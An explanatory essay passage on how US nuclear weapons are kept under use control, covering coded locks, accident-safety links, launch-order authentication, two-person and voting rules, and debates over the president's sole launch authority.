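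Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in 1987 that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was thought unable to detonate it without the code. A weapons designer whom Bellovin quotes compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says more cautiously that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Nobody outside the classified programmes can check the stronger claim, and people inside them have good reasons to keep quiet about any weakness.

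Bellovin's general rule, drawn from public information, is that designers should find one path that every detonation must take and block that path. The secret that unblocks it should not be inside the device, so that a thief who takes the device apart cannot learn how to arm it.

### Disabling a weapon on purpose

Command disable lets custodians make a weapon unusable on purpose. According to the Department of Defense, a person must start the process, which nonviolently disables essential components. The equipment may be inside or outside the weapon, and some weapons lack it.

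The American commander who had orders to destroy the Jupiters in Turkey would have had to improvise. Command disable gives a custodian in that position a prepared and much less dramatic option. It also covers the case the lock handled worst, when guards see they are about to lose a weapon and don't want to rely on it to resist attack for weeks.

The custodian must still decide in time, though, and a false alarm would mean losing a working weapon. A weapon can also have active protection, which avoids that delay because it needs no human decision, but it relies on sensors that detect only signs of an attack.

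### Accidents need different protection

A PAL is a security device, built to resist a person who is trying to defeat it, while safety devices guard against fires, crashes, lightning and faulty equipment. In 1961 a B-52 carrying two large bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and afterwards only one safety mechanism in one of the bombs was still working. No enemy was involved, so keeping codes secret would have made no difference.

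Modern American weapons surround the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Some energy has to get in for the weapon to work, so the barrier has gateways called strong links, which are tough switches that block energy unless they receive a particular signal. Inside the barrier are weak links, parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail early under stress. In a fire, the weak link should fail while the strong link is still holding, and this order matters more than the exact temperatures at which they fail. *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) gives an example in which the weak link fails at 450°F (about 230°C) and the strong link lasts until 1,100°F (about 590°C).

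Each weapon has two independent strong links. One responds to a signal of human intent and the other to the motions of a proper delivery, such as the acceleration and fall of a missile warhead. Sidney Drell, a physicist who studied warhead safety, wrote that analysis and tests gave confidence that one strong link would fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. Both would then fail in fewer than one in a million, which meets the official limit. As with the Air Force's five checkers, multiplying the odds is valid only if the failures are independent, so the two links typically respond to different patterns.

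The pattern is called the unique signal. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare it to a maze that allows no turning back. At each step the strong link receives one of two kinds of event, A or B. The right event advances the mechanism by one step, and the wrong one locks it in a safe condition. The modern signal has 24 steps, so it has 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences.

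When a weapon burns or breaks, its wiring, materials and software make some electrical patterns more likely than others, so the chance that an accident produces the right one can't be assumed to be one in 16.8 million. Nobody can work out all of these tendencies in advance, so Spray and Cooper want a pattern for which any tendency to repeat makes the correct sequence less likely than pure chance. They also require each event to travel separately, so that no damaged component can send out the whole pattern at once. For the same reason, a person has to supply the intent signal, and the weapon must not contain it.

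An operator who enters the pattern by typing 24 separate choices can easily make mistakes. Typing six hexadecimal digits would be easier, but engineers judged this unsafe because each keystroke would stand for four steps. They suggested that the operator instead insert an object that carries the pattern, such as a memory key.

Some older designs had a reset signal that allowed another attempt, and they used 47 steps instead of 24. PALs involve the same tradeoff, since a lock that allows more attempts needs a longer code. But steel teeth inside the strong link hold the unique signal's pattern permanently, and the signal is usually unclassified, since publishing it would not make lightning more likely to reproduce it. A PAL code has to be easy to change, and it has to be secret because publishing it would defeat the lock.

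The Department of Defense manual calls a nuclear weapon's safety and security "inseparable" and requires a safety assessment of any design for use control. For example, a mechanism that damages a warhead to stop a thief must not cause an accident. Bellovin found hints in several sources that the PAL works by controlling one of the strong links, though he could not confirm it.

### Who holds the codes

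A lock is only as good as the custody of its code. A thief with the right code needs neither luck nor engineering skill, and a commander without it has no usable weapon. (A disputed story about American missile launch codes set to eight zeros is, if true, an example of a coded lock with no secret at all.)

The military holds the PAL codes needed to unlock weapons, and the president's identification codes cannot unlock them. The PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, but individual weapon commanders do not have them. Deciding how widely to distribute them involves the always/never dilemma. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon nuclear official, warned in 1987 that keeping the codes in too many places could weaken control, while codes kept in too few might not survive an attack.

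Encryption eases this. Some air force bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form, and these are among the first things staff must destroy in an emergency. Bellovin infers that the message authorizing use could carry the key that decrypts them, so a base could hold its codes before a war without being able to use them. He also points out that the slowest radio link to submerged submarines carries about one bit a minute, which leaves little room for keys.

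Public sources contain less about who generates the codes. Either someone creates a code outside the lock and has to load it safely, or the lock generates its own and has to export it only to the right place. A copy might leak in either case.

The process of changing codes is better documented publicly. By the 1990s, custodians were using equipment built over a span of 30 to 40 years, and it was increasingly hard to maintain. Sandia, the laboratory that had built the first prototype link, replaced this equipment with a single Code Management System. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* reports that custodians use the system at headquarters and at bases in the field to store, change, check and track codes. The field kit is the size of a small suitcase. The system first went into operation for weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001.

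The most important improvement was encrypted recoding. In weapons that support it, the new code stays encrypted all the way into the lock, so the people who install it never see it. Sandia calls this a "no-knowledge" system. Under split knowledge, each custodian could still betray half a code, but a no-knowledge system leaves them nothing to betray, at least during recoding.

But custodians then have to trust the equipment. The system's software has about 160,000 lines, and a hidden flaw could expose codes or block their use even if every officer is loyal. The Department of Energy's 2026 order therefore requires, as well as guards and locks, measures to keep malicious content out of components, cybersecurity from design through maintenance, and assessments of whether anyone has corrupted weapon systems, including their codes.

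Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, assumes that intruders will eventually get into the command system and proposes that weapons store no private key for them to steal. The design is a Sandia research proposal, not a fielded system. Each weapon would contain a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences produce the same unpredictable numbers whenever it is switched on. The weapon would use these numbers to regenerate its private key when it needs to read a message. The command centre would encrypt its order with the weapon's public key and use its own private key to prove that it sent the order.

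Forden acknowledges that more research is needed on whether such circuits would stay stable over a weapon's lifetime. The command centre's private key would still need "extreme care". He suggests generating that key from a similar circuit, but people would then have to guard the circuit, because anyone who could operate it could send an order that every weapon would accept as genuine.

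## From the president's order to the launch crews

A coded lock is useful only if the code reaches the crew in time and the crew can tell who sent it. The United States uses two separate identity checks. The president proves his identity to a command centre, which then proves to the launch crews that the order is genuine, so the crews never check the president's identity themselves.

Public accounts of the process rely heavily on former insiders and disagree on some details. One of the fullest is *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) by Bruce Blair. He was a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, in the early 1970s and later a researcher at Princeton University.

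### What the biscuit proves

A military aide stays near the president at all times with a briefcase, known as the "football", that holds a menu of prepared strike options. Knight-Boyle and Hays (2026, *On the Precipice*) write that it also holds communications equipment, but Blair's article describes it as holding only plans. If the president wants to discuss a strike with advisers, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, a war room in the Pentagon, sets up a conference. Staff in the war room listen in and start preparing the order as soon as they can tell what it is likely to be.

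When the president announces his choice, staff in the war room challenge him to identify himself. He answers with a code from the "biscuit", reportedly a plastic card the size of an index card. The exchange takes a few seconds. A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new random code each day.

A correct answer proves that the speaker has the card. That is good evidence that he is the president, because hardly anyone else could have the card, get onto the secure line and sound like him. According to Blair, the command centres already hold all the codes that go into a launch order. The code on the card gives the officers a reason to send those codes, but it doesn't unlock anything itself.

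Presidents have not always looked after the card. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. A stranger who found the card would still have had to reach the war room and impersonate the president, so the greater danger was probably that the president could not prove his identity in the few minutes available.

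### The Emergency Action Message

The war room turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message (EAM), the short, preformatted, coded message that carries a US nuclear order to the forces. It is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains:

- the chosen war plan
- the time to launch
- an authentication code for the crews to check
- the codes that unlock the weapons

Knight-Boyle estimates that the war room could send this message within a minute of hearing the order, while Blair estimates a couple of minutes. The message goes out over several routes at once. Hays lists ultra-high-frequency radio, satellite links, and very-low-frequency signals, which can reach submarines under water and are sent from aircraft that trail a long antenna. An airborne command post also has the codes and equipment to send the order if an attack destroys the Pentagon.

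The message has to be short partly because the radio links that survive an attack may be slow. Bellovin says the slowest link to submarines carries one bit a minute. At that rate, 150 letters and digits would take almost thirteen hours to send. Faster links exist, but on a noisy channel every extra character can also arrive garbled.

A fixed layout also makes the message easier to check. If the same items always come in the same order, a crew can find the authentication code by its position and notice a missing character without having to interpret a sentence under stress. Such a short message can order a very large attack because planners have already worked out the targets and timing, so a plan number can stand for hundreds of weapons. Relying on prepared plans makes it harder to order anything else quickly. According to Blair, a prepared option takes minutes to execute, while a newly devised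 one takes hours to days.

The message leaves out nearly everything people normally use to judge an instruction, such as the reason for it. A crew can check that an order is authentic but has very little information for judging whether it is lawful.

### Sealed authenticators and one-time codes

The crews receive the message within seconds. They open a locked safe and take out a sealed authenticator, a card whose code they compare with the one in the order. According to Hays, the military distributes these cards in advance, and their codes are valid only for a certain time. The seal matters because crew members who had read the card could compose an order that would pass the check.

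If the codes match, the crew assumes that the order came from the president. Blair points out that the codes come from the command centres, so a match shows only that the sender had access to those codes.

The theory of such checks grew partly out of nuclear planning. In the 1960s and 1970s, American doctrine moved from using the whole arsenal at once to using selected groups of weapons. Crews then needed to know both that the president had given an order and that nobody had altered it. Mathematicians responded with one-time authentication codes. Whether today's sealed authenticators use exactly this method is secret, but a small example shows what a one-time code can do.

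Suppose there are only two possible orders, A and B. The sender and the crew hold identical sealed cards with a random string of bits, called a tag, for each order. The sender transmits an order followed by its tag. If the tag has *t* bits, there are 2<sup>t</sup> possible tags, so a forger who hasn't seen the card has a 2<sup>−t</sup> chance of guessing the right one. With 20 bits, the chance is slightly less than one in a million.

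Suppose the forger intercepts order A with its tag and wants to turn it into order B. He needs B's tag, which is unrelated to A's, so his chance is still 2<sup>−t</sup>. A faster computer doesn't help, because he can test a guess only by sending it to the crew. Anderson's toy scheme failed because a forger could use one real order to make another.

A card that lists a separate tag for every possible order can get long, but arithmetic can shorten it. The secret can instead be two random whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 100. The tag for order number *m* is the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by 101. If *a* is 37 and *b* is 58, the tag for order 12 is 98. A forger who sees that order and its tag still can't work out the tag for order 13. Every possible value of *a* fits what he has seen, each with a different *b*, and each gives a different tag for order 13, so his chance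 of guessing the right one is 1 in 101.

If the sender uses the same two numbers again, for order 20, the tag is 91. The forger now has two equations with two unknowns, so he can solve for *a* and *b* and forge any order he likes. Each secret pair of numbers fully protects only one message, so both sides need a new pair each time.

### Two people and two keys

Each Minuteman launch control centre has a crew of two officers. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require both of them to authenticate an order before they start a launch command. The crew then enters the war plan number, which sets the missiles' targets, and the unlock codes from the message. The two officers turn their launch keys together at the time given in the order. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes a control centre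 that is now a museum, the two key switches are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot reach both.

On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key needed for firing. Four people reportedly have to take part in a launch: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer.

Blair and Knight-Boyle give these times for the whole sequence:

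| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| President identifies himself with the biscuit | A few seconds |
| War room formats and sends the message | One minute to a couple of minutes |
| Minuteman crew completes its launch checklist | A little over a minute |
| First land-based missiles can launch | About two minutes after the crew receives the order |
| Up to 400 land-based missiles launched | Under five minutes after the president's order |
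| Submarine missiles ready to launch | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Bombers already on full alert near their targets | About eight hours |

Blair adds that if an order came without an earlier rise in alert, submarines would surface to confirm it. Hays writes that submarines do not surface to receive orders, because that would give away their position. Both can be true, since confirming a surprising order is separate from receiving it. Nobody can recall a land- or sea-based missile after launch.

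The two-person rule is meant to ensure that no one can carry out an unauthorized launch without a co-conspirator. Suppose each officer independently has a 1% chance of being willing to launch without an order. The chance of an unauthorized launch is then 1 in 10,000 if it requires both officers, but about 2%, or roughly two hundred times as high, if either can launch alone.

So it matters a great deal whether one officer could turn both keys alone. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) repeats accounts that launch officers independently worked out how to do this with a spoon and a piece of string. The other officer would presumably object if awake, but according to Blair (2015), crews slept on duty for years in violation of the rule, and the Air Force knowingly ignored the violations.

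By 1996, Air Force rules allowed one officer to sleep at a time, but both had to be awake whenever the container of sealed authenticators was unlocked, the blast door was open, or someone might have compromised a code. Both also had to be awake when a visitor was present, unless the visitor was one of certain senior commanders who knew no part of the current unlock codes and had never seen the studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen. The rules also kept any one person or courier team from handling a combination of codes that would reveal everything needed for a launch.

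### Two votes out of five

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, and any of the five can command any of the missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. An airborne command post can also cast a vote.

This is an example of k-of-n approval, a rule under which any *k* of *n* designated parties must agree before an action can proceed. The choice of *k* decides how the system trades the two halves of the always/never dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that a crew is compromised, meaning that it would vote to launch without a valid order, and let *q* be the chance that a crew is unavailable when a valid order comes. If the crews are independent of one another, then:

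Chance of unauthorized action = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>i</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>n−i</sup>

Chance of failure to act = the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *q*)<sup>i</sup> × *q*<sup>n−i</sup>

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* crews out of *n*. The top formula adds up the cases in which at least *k* crews are compromised, and the bottom one adds up those in which fewer than *k* are available.

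For 2-of-5 approval, take an invented 1% for *p* and 10% for *q*. The system fails to act if no crew is available, which has a probability of 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or if exactly one is, which has a probability of 5 × 0.9 × 0.1<sup>4</sup>. Together these come to 0.00046, or about 0.05%. The other values of *k* give very different results:

| Votes needed out of five | Unauthorized action | Failure to act |
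|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 41% |

Requiring all five crews to agree would make a conspiracy almost impossible, but the squadron would fail to carry out a valid order two times in five. Requiring only two keeps both risks at or below about one in a thousand.

These figures depend on the crews being fully independent, and in practice they are not. An attack on a missile field could knock out several control centres at once, and the five crews have related codes, the same equipment and the same training.

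The source of the bad order matters even more. All five crews receive the same message and check it against the codes issued to them. If the command centre sends a wrong order with the right codes, it will pass every crew's check. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of that happening. If the crews follow procedure, the chance of a wrongful launch is then at least about 0.1%. Voting protects against bad crews, but raising the number of votes from two to five does not reduce this risk.

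The crews could refuse, but the voting rule makes refusal hard to use as a safeguard. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six of the squadron's ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Each crew needs both its keys to vote, so four officers from different crews could withhold four votes, but a vote from an airborne command post could replace one of them. The officers would also have to reach the same decision separately, within a minute or two. Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, receives the message at the same time as the crews, and Blair thinks any order it sent to stop the launch would almost certainly arrive too late.

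### Stopping another crew's launch

If only one crew has sent a launch command, another crew can delay the launch. A single command, or vote, starts what U.S. Air Force rules call a "one-vote timer", which must run long enough for other crews to notice the command and inhibit it. In 1996 the minimum was 30 minutes on most of the force and six hours on a newer variant of the Minuteman control system that used radio as well as cable. A crew that sees signs of a launch command but has not received an authenticated order must begin inhibiting it immediately.

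The rules imply that a lone vote takes effect if nobody objects before the timer runs out, which makes the system somewhat better than the simple 2-of-5 calculation suggests. If four of the five crews are dead, the fifth can still carry out a valid order after a delay, so with the invented figures the chance of failure falls from 0.05% to 0.001%. A single renegade crew would succeed only if all four others were unable to stop it, a chance of about five in a million. Half an hour is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so launching on a single vote suits a crew that has survived an attack better than one trying to launch before the missiles arrive.

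Once a second vote comes in, there is probably no time to object. The National Park Service says a "launch in process" light then comes on and the silo doors open.

The peacetime rules also prevent a crew from taking advantage of the others' absence. At least two control centres must normally be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. If only one can, its crew gets a launch panel that holds only the code for stopping a launch, and the working panels stay under two-person control elsewhere. If one centre could launch a missile that no other centre could monitor and inhibit, someone must go to the silo and lock the missile in a safe position by hand. At higher states of alert, the crew may get a working panel back, but then two full crews must share duty in the control centre and both must authenticate the order. This fits Narang's observation that controls on nuclear forces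 loosen as war approaches.

The launch aircraft work under a similar rule. In peacetime, crews on the ground must keep resetting a "hold-off" timer before it reaches zero, which appears to lock the aircraft out of the missiles. If all the ground crews were dead, the timer would run out and the aircraft could take over.

### When crews needed no outside code

For years, Minuteman crews could launch without receiving an unlock code from anyone. The first missiles went on alert in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. *ICBM Command and Control*, a history by Adkins, an Air Force major, describes how commands travelled from the control centres to the silos over buried cable with no encryption or authentication. The cable had a tough casing filled with pressurized air. If something cut into it, the pressure dropped and set off an alarm, and the crew sent guards to investigate. Farm machinery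 was usually a more likely cause than sabotage.

This protected the missiles reasonably well from outsiders but not from their own crews. In 1973 the Air Force began encrypting the traffic on most of the force, and in 1974 and 1975 it added authentication to some older missiles. These changes made it much harder to send a false command along the cable. But the equipment in a silo could verify only that a command came from a real control centre, not that the officers there had received an order.

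Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, believed that the coded locks he had ordered for the Minuteman force guarded against unauthorized launches. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts telling him that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set all the locks to 00000000. The crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara replied. In Blair's account, the generals worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order.

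The Air Force denied this. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the military answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relayed a *Foreign Policy* report.

Blair replied in 2015 with the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 manual shows a panel with eight dials and states that they will "under normal conditions" be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had a step for a crew member to turn the switch that enabled the missiles, but no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual shows a new panel and adds a step for entering an unlock code.

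Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains the change. To prevent an unauthorized launch while one officer slept, the command needed to end each control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". From then on, the unlock code would arrive in the Emergency Action Message.

These documents suggest how both sides could be partly right. The enabling code seems to have been stored in the control centre's equipment, and the zeros may have been the dial setting that released it. The Air Force would then be right that the code itself was not eight zeros. But that would hardly matter to McNamara, because the crew would still not have had to wait for a secret code. Blair's main claim, that the crews did not need an outside code before 1977, is well supported.

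Blair did use the wrong name for the device. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) points out that he confused a permissive action link (PAL) with a control on the launcher, which would not protect a warhead that a thief had removed from the missile. PALs guarded against seizure, whereas the codes on missiles in the United States were a check on the American officers who operated them. The zeros did not particularly surprise Bellovin, given how much the Pentagon feared that a faulty lock would prevent a launch.

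The reason for the 1977 change is less clear. That year Blair had co-written an article warning that terrorists might seize a control centre, and both he and Bellovin have linked the change to his warnings. According to the official history, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Those crews would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts, so it wanted a technical safeguard to replace the second person keeping watch. Both may have contributed.

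The Air Force changes the launch codes every year across its nine missile squadrons, using material from the National Security Agency. MilitarySpot's *ICBM launch codes changed remotely* reports that crews have now sent the new codes to the silos from their control centres, a job that previously required maintenance teams to visit each silo.

Submarines were the last to change. Blair dates the locks on bombers to 1970, those on land-based missiles to 1977 and those on submarines to 1997. Until then, a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders was technically able to launch its missiles. Knight-Boyle also gives 1997, as the year in which the Pentagon finished fitting the Trident Coded Control Device, a lock that requires a code from outside the submarine. (Her source is a Pentagon report from February 1995, which can only have given 1997 as a target, but Blair's date agrees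 with it.)

According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal pre-delegation allowed the commander of North American air defence to use small nuclear weapons against an attack, under strict conditions, until 1992. Submarine crews could still physically launch without authority for about five more years, until the lock was installed. They now have to receive a message first, so a submarine cut off from every command centre cannot fire, even in retaliation for the attack that cut it off.

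## The president's sole authority and the missing legal check

The US president has sole authority to order nuclear use. The launch procedure authenticates him and his order, but no step checks whether the decision is lawful or sensible. He can consult his advisers, but even if they all object, he can still issue the order with valid codes.

The arrangement began as a restraint on the military, which helps explain why it contains so little restraint on the president.

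### A limit on generals

The first atomic bombings did not follow a direct order from the president. In July 1945 the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved a directive to General Carl Spaatz, the air force commander. It named four possible target cities and told him to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Knight-Boyle concludes from the records that President Truman may have broadly authorized the plan but did not give the final order. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

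Presidential control of nuclear weapons began with an order to stop using them. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Early that morning, Japan had offered to surrender. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and according to the commerce secretary's diary, he said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

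Truman then controlled the bombs by keeping them away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to a civilian commission and let the president decide when the military would receive any. Truman said that November that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb's use, but Wellerstein points out that the Act does not cover use. The bombs had no locks, so anyone with a bomb could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to have custody. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

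Two months later the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, adopted a policy paper called NSC-30. It left the decision on atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required", and set no test for making it. The power still rests mostly on policy tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that the president had this decision for historical rather than logical reasons.

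### From restraint to speed

Over the next decade the main argument for sole authority changed from preventing use to making fast use possible. In the late 1940s the Air Force's bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, a president might have less than ten minutes to choose a response, which seemed too little time for a committee to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he wondered how anyone could apply reason in the six minutes he might have to react to "a blip on a radar scope".

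Wellerstein also notes that requiring several people to agree could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to paralyse the system by killing one of them, or might expect them to disagree.

Both arguments are much stronger for retaliation than for first use. A president who chooses when to start a nuclear war usually has time to consult someone, yet the procedure is the same in both cases. Blair saw the procedure's removal of launch authority from the military as a great virtue. But in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, he said that Cold War thinking had assumed "sane leadership at the top".

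### Eisenhower's advance permissions

The president could also delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower had poor warning of an attack and no reliable way to get an order to his forces quickly. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had.

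That April Eisenhower gave air-defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further and let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to reach him. Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much freedom and was closely involved in drafting the instructions. But a commander would still have had to judge for himself whether an attack was major and whether there was time to wait.

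In a memorandum of January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left in place the instructions that gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The next year he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, so for a time the government was adding physical barriers to unauthorized use while keeping those permissions.

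Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, left even less to anyone's judgement. From 1957 to 1968 it called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The published description does not make the response depend on which of the two had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended significant changes. Johnson told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, and further amendments aimed to remove the automatic elements.

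Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, the last known one in 1992. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually saw that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The benefits had also shrunk, because better warning and communications made a commander less likely to be cut off. Ending pre-delegation removed the danger Bundy had described and made the president's own judgement matter even more.

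### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It maintained that a launch officer did not need to know, and Hering replied that he did because he was a human being.

Neither Hering's question nor a refusal would have stopped a launch, because two other crews in his squadron could have supplied the votes. The Air Force also had reason to worry that a crew waiting for an explanation might not retaliate in time. But the training gave Hering no way to answer his question, because authenticating an order reveals nothing about the president's state of mind.

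A year later, in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had the same worry. Richard Nixon's behaviour concerned him so much that he told military officials to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. This might have stopped an impulsive order if the officer who took the president's call had chosen to make another call before acting, but it could not have stopped a president who insisted. Wellerstein cites William Perry, a later defense secretary, who confirmed that the secretary is mainly an adviser and that a determined president can easily go around him. Schlesinger's instruction could also have delayed a proper order if the Soviet Union had attacked that summer.

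General Mark Milley did something similar after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was the president's senior military adviser but had no power to approve or cancel a launch. He told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order, which could have brought one more senior officer into the conversation. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack, which addressed the separate danger that Beijing would misread the turmoil and act first.

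A year before Milley's intervention, Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020) argued that senior officials were badly placed to improvise this kind of obstruction, because a prepared strike takes only minutes. Such obstruction also raises a constitutional problem, because a general who can quietly delay a mad order can also delay a sound one he dislikes. Truman had claimed sole authority to keep such choices away from officers.

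Stories about officers stepping in to stop a president still spread easily. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes during a meeting about Iran. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes* reported that nobody had verified the claim, that the White House called it false, and that no formal mechanism lets a senior officer veto a launch.

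### Would officers refuse an unlawful order?

People who have worked inside the system usually answer Hering's question by pointing to the officers between the president and the weapons. American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons, so a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose.

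Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the first, sensors have detected an attack and everyone is short of time. In the second, the president calls without any warning of an attack, and officers have time to ask why. Kehler said he would first have asked his own operations centre what was going on, and then whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If there was no clear reason to be discussing nuclear weapons, the officer's duty would be to say "we need more information", and in the end to refuse an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, said more bluntly, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it".

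Lawyers also review the prepared strike options long before a crisis. They can check the targets and weigh the expected civilian deaths against a stated military aim, but they cannot know whether that aim will make sense on the day a president picks the option. If the president asks for a new option, lawyers review that too, but more quickly.

In practice, this protection depends on very few people: the senior officers at the command centre the president calls, and probably the head of Strategic Command. Launch crews can hardly judge an order's legality, because the message they receive doesn't include the reasons for it. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order to be legal if it comes down the chain of command from competent authority. An AI that receives a doubtful order through a verified account may have the same trouble as a launch crew.

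Officers who refuse a launch order would take a large personal risk. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, and no court would rule on the order before they had to decide. The president could also look for someone more willing. The *Los Angeles Times* opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) casts doubt on refusal as a workable check on a president who will "fire and replace" anyone in his way. Wellerstein took the 2017 Senate hearing to mean that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insists.

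Refusing an order is even harder during a war. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he concedes that there isn't much protection against one who is "erratic in a war". In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans. The president's side would have to demonstrate that the strike would save them, but the officers judging that claim would not be lawyers and would be in the middle of a war.

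Kehler and Weaver are probably right about an unprovoked order in peacetime. They offer much less reassurance about a reckless order late in a losing war, because that order might well be lawful and the duty to refuse covers only unlawful orders.

### Adding a second signature

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes adding a legal check to the launch procedure. Before a nuclear first strike, the secretary of defense or a designee would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. The requirement would lapse "under conditions of enemy attack" so that it would not slow retaliation.

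Betts, a political scientist, and Waxman, a law professor, wanted to prevent officers from carrying out a president's rash order without question, but also from refusing a proper order because they doubted it or found it immoral. They thought that relying on disobedience without clear legal backing was unreliable and bad for civilian control. Their rule would give officers a firm legal reason to refuse an uncertified order and little excuse to refuse a certified one. The second check would also help if a rogue aide or a hacker inserted a false order.

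Requiring more people makes it more likely that someone will be unreachable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the president, the secretary and the attorney general can each be reached 90% of the time, independently. An order would then be blocked 10% of the time if it needed only the president, and 27% of the time if it needed all three. Giving each of the two officials one equally reachable designee would lower the 27% to about 12%. For a first strike, which can usually wait a few hours, the added risk seems modest.

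The harder objections concern the certifiers. The president appoints both of them and can dismiss them, so they may not be very independent, and a president intent on a strike could choose people who will sign. If they refused, two unelected officials would be overruling an elected commander-in-chief. Somebody would also have to decide when "conditions of enemy attack" exist, possibly during a confused crisis. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, which argues against new limits, notes that neither official now has a formal role in the process.

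Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, argues that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is some evidence in the system's favor, but Wellerstein finds such arguments weak because they overestimate how stable the system has been. The Furtherance orders, for example, stood for eleven years before officials decided they were too dangerous.

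According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, many other nuclear states at least formally give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in the decision, although the details are often unclear.

### Asking Congress, or forbidding first use

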